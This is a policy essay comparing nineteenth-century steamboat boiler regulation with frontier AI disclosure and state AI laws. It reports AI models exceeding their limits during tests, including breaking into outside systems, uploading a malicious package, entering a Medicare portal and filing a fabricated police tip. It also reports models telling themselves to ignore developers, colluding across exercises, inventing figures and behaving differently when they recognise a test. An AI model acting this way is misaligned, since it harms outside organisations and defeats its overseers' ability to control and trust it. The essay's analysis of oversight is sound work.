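The inspectors' own statistics need some care. In 1857 they used Lloyd's steamboat directory to compare the five years before the law with the five years after, and said the law's benefit could "no longer be a matter of doubt". Denault's figures also show a drop, from 69 explosions on the western rivers in 1848–52 to 29 in 1853–57. But in 1859 the inspectors reported far smaller losses than in any year since the law took effect, while Denault counts 137 deaths from explosions that year, the most of any year from 1853 to 1860. The inspectors' year ended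 in the autumn and their total included other accidents, which may explain some of the difference.

### Burke and the economists

"Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), by the historian John Burke, is the best-known account of the laws. As Langlois and fellow economists summarise it, Americans at first believed that an owner's self-interest was enough to protect the public. Explosions killed thousands of people, scientists and engineers joined the public outcry, and Congress gradually replaced a failed system with a better one. The economists call this a "Whig history", a story of steady progress from error to enlightenment, and object that Burke never tested whether the old system was failing. He had little data to test it with, since estimates of person-miles appeared only in the 1970s.

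The economists are right that boats became much safer before Congress passed an effective law. Explosions per person-mile fell to about a sixth of their 1825–30 level by 1845–52, and then to about a quarter of that after 1852. Burke's account leaves out the first decline.

But the first change does not show that self-interest was enough. By the 1840s progress had nearly stopped, and explosions killed about 150 people a year on the western rivers in 1845–52. Then inspectors began testing boilers and licensing engineers, and the rate fell by about two-thirds more than the existing trend would explain. Owners could have paid for such tests themselves at any time. Inspectors' salaries came to $56,300 a year nationwide, or about $450,000 over eight years. If the law prevented roughly 1,000 deaths on the western rivers alone, that is about $450 per life. The true cost was higher, because owners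 also had to buy equipment and keep boats idle during inspections. Even so, the cost per life compares well with the $2,500 that Frederick King won for being scalded on the *New World*.

Burke was therefore right about what matters most for the 1852 Act, though he had not proved it. The old system had made boats safer but still left a cheap and effective precaution unused.

Denault's 1993 thesis sought to explain the whole improvement in safety since the 1820s, most of which came before the 1852 Act. Bernhardt reports that Denault thought regulation "may have been only a contributing factor", alongside research, better boilers, insurance, legal changes and experience. That is compatible with what he and his co-authors found a year later, that the Act had a "dramatic initial effect". Denault also argued that people learn to use a technology over time and that "the first practitioners pay the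 highest cost in accidents".

Finally, the economists suggest, less convincingly, that the government may have done more for safety by funding and publishing research than by regulating. They did not test this, because their equation contains no measure of research. The timing also counts against the idea, since the Patent Office report on explosions came out in 1849, yet deaths per person-mile were a third higher in 1849–52 than in 1845–48. Research may have contributed to the slow improvement of earlier years, and it certainly helped Congress decide what to put in the law. The law also gave engineers who had ignored the Franklin Institute's findings for 15 years a new reason to learn about low water, because inspectors could now refuse them a licence.

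### Snags, fires and collisions

All these rates cover only boiler explosions. Paskoff, in *Troubled Waters*, attributes the largest number of steamboat disasters to hazards in the rivers themselves, such as shoals, ice, sunken trees and the wrecks of other boats. Boiler tests did not address these hazards. In 1857 the supervising inspectors reported that collisions were causing the most deaths, and the next year they admitted that deaths and losses had risen again, mainly because of fires.

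Langlois and colleagues compare steamboat explosions, which killed about 28 people per billion person-miles in 1853–60, with American cars, which killed about 26 people per billion vehicle-miles in 1987. Cars often carry more than one person, so the risk per person-mile was lower than the car figure suggests. The steamboat figure also leaves out people who burned or drowned in accidents that did not start with the boiler.

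## What AI companies disclose about hazards, and what rules they support

After 1852, licensed steamboat engineers had to tell inspectors about defects in their own boats. Frontier AI companies publish far more about their failures than steamboat owners did, but the law requires little of this disclosure. The companies choose the tests, write up the results and mostly decide when to publish them. In 2026, a Philadelphia police department and the Australian government each learned that an AI model had misused one of their websites almost three months earlier.

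### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers hacking tasks, safeguards against misuse, behaviour in extreme situations and whether the model could help someone make dangerous weapons. It also covers "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

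Anthropic's own staff ran most of these tests. Outside organisations with early access ran a few, which the card labels. Readers can see which tests a model failed but cannot easily spot any that nobody thought to run.

This gap mattered in 2026, when Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. In a September assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real.

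Anthropic has since added such a test. Claude Mythos 5, the worst performer, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. But in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The result therefore may not show what they would do on a real network. A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, limits what companies can promise in any system card.

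Companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then add. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The companies write these documents themselves and can change them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

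### Anthropic's incident reports

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three of the break-ins. An outside partner had built the tests, and the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. In the worst of the three, Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

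Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and missed some. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it found a fourth case from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found nothing else as serious. Nobody outside the company could have done this search without its records.

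The company also revised its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe the real targets were part of a simulation. By September it thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Researchers reran Mythos 5 with stronger hints that the network was real, and the model generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

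The early disclosure was worth making even though its explanation was partly wrong. Six weeks before the fuller account appeared, other developers learned from it that they should check whether their own tests were connected to the internet. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. The investigation is a much stronger check than a system card gets, but Anthropic could have declined it.

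A third report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), followed on 9 October. It covers four kinds of behaviour: Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web access. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and limited the detail about each case, partly because the organisations had asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

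Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a sensitive police form while inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

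Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal real-world impact. This seems fair for the tip, which the police found marked as spam in the website's records. But Anthropic's controls had not stopped the tip, and a more convincing one might have reached a detective.

### What OpenAI published, and what it kept back

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their controls and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It did not disclose that its agents (models that take actions on their own) had also taken over a German-language coding wiki. Outside researchers reported the takeover after tracing more than 15,000 edits going back to mid-May.

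OpenAI said it had kept quiet because the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Engadget also cites a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks and stayed silent while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. Both explanations could be true. Even if researchers learned nothing new from the wiki case about how models misbehave, the people who ran the wiki had good reason to want to know who was editing it.

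Eleven days after confirming the incident, OpenAI announced rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can now flag a case for safety staff to review. OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases involving outsiders can take longer, and legal or security duties can delay the details. An employee who disagrees with a disclosure decision can appeal to senior management.

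These deadlines are useful only after someone has noticed a problem and the reviewers have decided how complex it is. The longest track also covers many of the cases where a model has affected someone outside the company.

OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to summaries of its own work, telling itself to ignore messages from developers. In another, models used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers between training exercises that were supposed to be separate. In a third, a model searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for other people's leaked access keys, then made up earnings figures it could not find. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to a later Fortune article, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

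*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by outside evaluators from public documents, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts do not show whose models behave worst, because Anthropic may simply have described more of its incidents in enough detail to qualify. If readers treated the list as a ranking, they would punish the company that disclosed the most.

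The evaluators also found that many public accounts had too little detail to grade or interpret easily. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators have access to activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript, which let other people examine the company's interpretation. Its October report gives outsiders much less information.

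### Three months to tell the victims

The delays differ in length and cause.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models upload files to public sites | First case in October 2025 | OpenAI publishes it on 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | Anthropic publishes it on 9 September | About 8 months |
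| OpenAI agents edit the German wiki | From mid-May 2026 | Researchers and Reuters report it around early September | Over 3 months |
| An OpenAI model enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI tells the agency on 10 September | 84 days |
| Claude sends the false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic tells the police on 7 October | 81 days |

*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay. The delay was actually closer to three months. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police heard about the incident only on the Wednesday before the company published its report.

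These figures combine the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it took to report it. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would help only with slow disclosure, as when a company knows about an incident for weeks and says nothing, which Reuters reported of OpenAI and the wiki. It would not help when a company finds an old case in its records and reports it the next day, because the problem there is monitoring.

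The Medicare breach caused the most serious diplomatic trouble. The model entered a restricted portal for health-insurance statistics. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the model may have compromised three other government systems.

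Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays inside the Australian government as well. Those delays could have slowed the government's response, but they do not explain why OpenAI took 84 days to contact the agency.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product the following month. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the task a user had authorised and one of whether it honestly reported what it had done. A model that does poorly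 on both may exceed its instructions and then hide it.

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that it takes its tests seriously, because cancelling a flagship product costs a company far more than publishing a warning. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but argues that a private firm should not make such decisions alone. OpenAI chose the tests and the passing mark, and it could have lowered the mark without telling anyone. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

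### Public warnings

The heads of the leading companies have warned about catastrophe for years. In May 2023, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A more specific warning came in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies wrote that there was a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI. They asked the government to invest more in protecting hospitals, water systems and other infrastructure.

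Public Citizen's press release *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* objected that companies signing the letter were also fighting rules on their own products. The consumer group identified a real difference between asking for better public defences and asking for rules on one's own products. A company can sincerely want hospitals to have better defences and still prefer that taxpayers pay for them while it keeps control of its own releases. But some warnings concern the companies' own conduct. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that it supported a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing AI development.

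Companies can also hold back a true warning because saying that a product is dangerously powerful can sound like advertising. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for a candid account of an internal model that it had temporarily taken offline. OpenAI kept that account off its official social-media feed because it feared that people would take it for hype.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires some of this disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important changes. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an independent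 audit. Developers may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must justify doing so. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model, or theft of the model, counts only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

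The Medicare breach, the false tip and the wiki edits injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report on any of them. Some of OpenAI's cases of models hiding their mistakes come closer to falling under the rule on deception, but the developer would be the first to judge whether they had increased catastrophic risk. Even a required report goes to the state, so a police department might still not hear about the incident.

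Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events", and he wanted lawmakers to expand them. European rules have a similar gap. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents fits neither category well.

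New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's model, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline would have made a difference to the three incidents above only if New York's definition covered them.

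Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further on checking compliance and also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 and could show the public whether a company had followed its own framework, but they will be much less useful if the framework is vague or the auditor depends on the company for future work.

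### Federal bills and the attempt to override the states

AI companies often argue that they should not have to follow 50 sets of state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

Congress returned to the question in June 2026 with a 269-page draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have undergone audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed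 it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft's audits would have been more frequent than those in Illinois, so a supporter of strict rules could reasonably have been tempted to back the draft. The risk was that states would lose their powers immediately, while the federal system would take time to set up.

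*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September Senate draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. It would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Under a rule like this, OpenAI would no longer have had sole control over the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

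Congress had not adopted a national standard by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think the new Congress could adopt a federal standard and toughen oversight. Since House Democrats rejected the June draft, they will probably want stricter federal rules before they agree to override state laws. Trump could still veto a bill he considered too strict.

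### Which companies supported which rules

The companies' positions have depended heavily on what each bill would require of them. California's SB 1047, which was stricter than SB 53, would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down and to undergo an annual outside audit, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he feared it would give the public a false sense of security.

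| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Google and Meta | Opposed SB 1047 |
| 21 August 2024 | OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 and argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI |
| 21 August 2024 | Anthropic | After winning amendments, wrote that SB 1047's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" |
| 26 August 2024 | Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Said California should probably pass SB 1047 |
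| March 2025 | OpenAI and Google | Asked the White House for federal rules that would take precedence over state AI laws |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year freeze on state laws |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European agreements in place of its own rules |
| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Welcomed the RAISE Act and asked for national legislation |

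OpenAI and Anthropic found transparency laws easier to accept than SB 1047. SB 53 mostly required large developers to do what they had already promised, so it added little to their obligations while binding competitors who had promised less. Anthropic has supported regulation more than OpenAI has, but even Anthropic asked for changes that weakened SB 1047 before giving the bill lukewarm approval. A company's position on rules that could prevent a product launch, such as the Senate's power to block models, would be better evidence of its views.

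Political spending makes it harder to judge which rules AI companies support. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. The fund opposed Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, in his campaign for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is not OpenAI's official position, but it is still relevant. Meta set up its own funds in 2025 to support state candidates who favoured lighter AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

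Federal lobbying records are less informative because they list bills and topics but need not show which side the company took. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, while Anthropic reported $720,000 and Meta about $24 million. Meta's total also covers lobbying on many subjects besides AI.

### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. As Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

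The suit gives companies some reason to say less. A plaintiff can use an executive's public statement to argue that the company knew about a danger and went ahead anyway. A competitor that never warned anyone leaves less evidence of this kind, and company lawyers will presumably notice that whatever the court decides.

Legal risk may do little to discourage general warnings. Executives have been talking about extinction since at least 2023, so another speech adds little to the case against them. Silence also has legal risks. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publicly traded companies must tell investors about important risks to their business. A manufacturer can also be liable for hiding a known danger from its customers.

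Legal risk is more likely to discourage incident reports than general warnings. A report that a particular model broke into 15 systems or deceived its monitors identifies a defect in a product, which a speech about extinction does not. Those details help other developers, but they also help anyone suing over the same model. OpenAI's framework already lets the company delay publication because of legal obligations, and a cautious lawyer could find many reasons to use that exception.

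Congress faced a similar conflict with railroads. Federal law requires them to report accidents but bars the use of those reports in suits for damages over the same accidents. SB 53 offers weaker protection, since it exempts incident reports from public-records requests but a court could still order a company to hand over its own records. Even the railroad rule would not have prevented the November suit, which relies on public statements and seeks a halt to development, not damages.

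The suit is too recent to have had a measurable effect. If it is discouraging disclosure, OpenAI's reports should become fewer, later or vaguer than they were in September and October, while journalists and victims reveal more incidents that the company had known about. A fall in the number of reports alone would not prove that the suit is discouraging disclosure, because the models might have started to behave better.

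## Which steamboat lessons hold for frontier AI and which do not

Lawmakers who want honest reports about AI could copy the rule that keeps railroads' accident reports out of damages suits, and steamboat history suggests other rules to copy or avoid. Each of these lessons assumes that something worked or failed on steamboats for a particular reason and that the same reason applies to AI. Several popular lessons get the steamboat history wrong, although critics of historical comparisons usually attack the claim about AI.

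### Candid reports and lawsuits

Under the 1852 Act, an engineer had to report serious accidents or lose his licence. If he had let the water run low, his report could be a confession to an offence that carried a $100 fine, or prison if the boiler had exploded. Congress also let local inspectors summon witnesses and question them under oath, but did not protect the witnesses from the consequences of their answers. Owners had a similar reason to prefer silence, because they were liable for injuries from "known defects" and an engineer's written warning could make a hidden defect known.

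Nobody seems to have counted the reports that engineers held back, so this argument rests on incentives. Aviation offers better evidence that protection works. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

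AI developers are in the engineer's position, because they hold the logs and know about most incidents first. A company could report a scandal to hide it, but lawmakers can limit that by protecting the report and not the facts in it. An injured person could still use the model's logs or question employees, and the company would still have to tell the people it had harmed.

In *Regulation, Liability, and Computer Security*, Schneier (2005) said he had argued for a couple of years that legal liability could solve the economic problems behind bad computer security. He then linked to an essay that used high-pressure steam engines to argue for regulation instead, and thought it worth more consideration.

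The history of steamboats supports that essay. Congress presumed owners negligent after an explosion, yet few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay. The largest AI companies can easily pay ordinary damages, so lawsuits should work better against them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues also point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that an American company can be negligent even if it follows its industry's usual practice. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio, although few tugs had one. By the same reasoning, a court could have faulted a steamboat owner who refused to buy a cheap and effective pump.

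But a company cannot pay more than it has, so lawsuits alone give it no more reason to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt it ten times over than one that would bankrupt it once. Kierans and colleagues describe how Congress dealt with this for nuclear power in 1957 by capping liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. Victims could expect quick payment, but the cap did not limit the damage a reactor might do.

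### Who pays and chooses the inspector

Under the 1838 law, inspectors collected their fees from the owners whose boats they were judging. The 1852 law put inspectors on salary, and explosions fell. Congress also voided any inspection by someone who had a personal interest in the boat or whose business partner had one. But the law changed many other things too, so we cannot tell from the steamboat figures how much of the improvement came from the way inspectors were paid.

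Economists tested the idea in the Indian state of Gujarat around 2010. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

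Frontier AI companies still choose most of their outside testers. A tester who hopes for early access to the next model has some reason not to embarrass the company over the current one. This lesson holds better than most because the incentive is the same and there is experimental evidence from another industry.

A developer could fairly object that independent inspectors might know too little. Few people can judge a frontier model, and many of them work for the companies or want to. Congress faced the same problem in 1838, when it barred boilermakers from inspecting, and in 1852 it responded by hiring experienced engineers on salaries of up to $2,000. A government would have to pay far more, relative to other officials, to hire good AI researchers. The law-review note *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors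 have offices inside nuclear plants but report to regional administrators outside them. The inspectors can learn how a plant works without depending on its owner for their pay.

Paying inspectors a salary does not guarantee that they will be strict either. A few months after New York's new inspectors started work, Scientific American complained that they had been too easy on owners.

### Specifying a test

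In 1838 Congress asked for "a thorough examination" and left each inspector to decide what that meant. In 1852 it set a test pressure and ordered the Treasury to supply instruments "of uniform construction" so that inspectors in Pittsburgh and New Orleans would get comparable results. The state AI laws are closer to the 1838 approach, since developers must assess catastrophic risks but largely choose how.

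Testing a boiler with water pressure checks whether it is strong enough not to burst, but researchers have no comparable measurement of how close a model is to causing a disaster. Lawmakers could therefore easily require the wrong test and make people overconfident.

Bridge engineers made this mistake at Tacoma Narrows in Washington State, where a suspension bridge collapsed in a 40-mile-an-hour wind in November 1940, four months after opening. Holloway's *From Bridges and Rockets, Lessons for Software Systems* describes the doubts of Theodore Condron, an engineer who reviewed the design for a government lender. The main span was 72 times as long as the bridge was wide, while no other recent bridge on Condron's list had a ratio above 47. He relented partly because tests on scale models in California had agreed with the designer's theory. Those tests had measured only how far a deck would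 bend sideways, but the Tacoma deck heaved up and down and then twisted.

Lawmakers can avoid some of this risk by specifying how testing happens without setting a pass mark. They could say who runs the tests, how long the testers get, which logs they may read and whether they may publish what they find. Those rules would still be useful if a particular test turned out to be poor.

### When the machine can recognise the inspection

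A weak boiler seam opens under pressure whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). It might behave well because it expects someone to check, or it might do something harmful because it has concluded that no real person can get hurt, as newer Claude models may have done in Anthropic's simulated break-in.

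A model is more like a steamboat's engineer than its boiler because it may recognize when it is being tested. An engineer applying for a licence knew the inspectors were examining him. He could give the right answer about low water and still hang a wrench on the safety valve that night. Even licensed crews regularly ran well above the legal pressure.

Congress therefore added other safeguards to the examination. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, and they checked boats between annual inspections. Supervising inspectors could visit a boat whenever they thought it useful. Anyone who overloaded a valve faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison.

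Most of these precautions have AI equivalents. A developer can cut a model off from the internet with controls the model cannot change, and can monitor what it does in ordinary use. Car regulators learned to monitor cars in a similar way after Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised laboratory emissions tests. Researchers had found the excess pollution by measuring it on the road. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, after which the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

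Monitoring works best against misbehaviour that happens often. A model that caused harm only when a rare opportunity arose could pass every test and then behave well for months, so the hydrostatic test is a poor guide to that problem.

### Regulating the machine or its effects

In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler advises governments to regulate a technology's effects on people, not the technology itself. "We didn't regulate the railroad tracks and switches", he writes, but the effects of using them, such as rates and worker safety.

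The steamboat laws are a strong counterexample. The parts of the 1838 Act closest to Wheeler's advice punished crews for deaths and made it easier to sue owners after an explosion. Economists have found no clear sign that the Act reduced explosions, though their test could have missed a modest effect. The 1852 Act regulated the thickness of the iron, the depth of the water and the pump that supplied it, and explosions fell sharply. Wheeler's railroad example is also doubtful. Congress protected railroad workers in 1893 largely by regulating equipment, requiring automatic couplers and power brakes on trains.

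His better argument is that AI has too many uses for one agency to oversee. A steamboat boiler did one job, but one AI model can screen job applicants and write software. A labour regulator probably understands unfair hiring better than an AI inspector would, so it makes sense to regulate many uses separately.

But some dangers arise before anyone puts the model to use. In 2026, models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still testing them. No rule about hiring or medicine would have covered that. Wheeler also assumed that human-like AI was not developing at an alarming pace, which made it easier for him to set aside dangers from the technology itself.

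### Did the science have to come first?

Software safety expert Nancy Leveson made the best-known comparison between boilers and computers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, which she presented at a software engineering conference (Leveson, 1992). In the 1994 version, she wrote that computers had caused few accidents so far because people had been cautious about letting them control dangerous equipment, and that this use was growing quickly.

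*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) says that engineers added safety devices without success because they did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler. It dates effective procedures to well after the middle of the nineteenth century, once engineers understood how steam is generated. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) credits the large fall in accidents to engineering standards that came almost a century after the first steamboat explosion.

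On the western rivers, though, explosions fell in 1853, while people were still arguing about red-hot iron. An inspector with a water pump could find a weak boiler without knowing how steam forms. Leveson may also have been thinking of factories and locomotives, where Congress had not required inspection. Her account also fits the fusible alloy, a safety device that failed because nobody understood how the metal would melt under pressure. But if lawmakers concluded from her history that they should wait until researchers can explain how AI models work, they would be relying on a claim that was not true of steamboats.

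The case for publicly funded research still holds for frontier AI. The Franklin Institute's cheap experiments corrected a dangerous belief about steam pressure, but few working engineers could get the results or understand them. An AI research programme should therefore pay someone to turn its findings into instructions. A hospital's computer staff, for example, need to know what an AI agent should never have access to.

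Public research is harder for frontier AI than it was for steamboats in one way, because the Franklin Institute could build a boiler but a university cannot build a frontier model. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites an estimate that one training run of 10^26 calculations cost about $155 million in 2024. Researchers can study smaller models, as the Institute did with a glass boiler 14 inches long, but they may miss anything that appears only at full size. To study the full-size models, they need the companies' permission. A government could require companies to give researchers access as a condition of selling the models.

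Leveson also argues that modern accidents often happen when every part works as its designers intended but the parts interact badly. She gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight. Steamboats had accidents like this too. A stopped pump and a burning fire were each normal at a landing, but together they could uncover a flue. In the worst of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the danger came from a faulty internet setting as well as from the model, so inspecting the model alone might not have revealed it.

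### Precise rules, a central agency and rules on use

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a July 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, draws on the steamboat laws to recommend precise rules for AI, a central agency to enforce them, and regulation of how people use the technology. All three lessons are reasonable, but the history supports them less clearly than the note suggests.

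The note argues that the 1838 Act failed because Congress left the details of inspection for later, and it criticises California's vetoed SB 1047 for leaving technical details to a state agency and a board. But in 1838 Congress gave nobody the job of filling in the details, so each inspector decided for himself. The 1852 Act did delegate that job. Its nine supervising inspectors had to write common rules and settle differences between local boards, and within a year they had adopted specifications for pumps. SB 1047's board was closer to the 1852 arrangement than to the 1838 one.

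A precise rule helps only if it is also right. The 1838 Act specifically required crews to open the safety valve at every stop, which may have made some stops more dangerous. The Act was also specific about lifeboats, contrary to the note's description of it as equally vague. It required two or three boats that could each carry at least 20 people, but left a gap by not requiring river steamers to carry any.

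The 1852 Act restricted how licensed crews ran their boats more than the note says. The note mentions only limits on pressure and a ban on tampering with equipment, but the Act also made it an offence to let the boiler water fall too low, restricted gunpowder and other dangerous cargo, and limited deck passengers on voyages of 500 miles or more. It also had the supervising inspectors write rules for boats passing each other. The note is right that Congress did not ban racing. Regulating use is still good advice for AI, but on steamboats the harder part was getting crews to obey.

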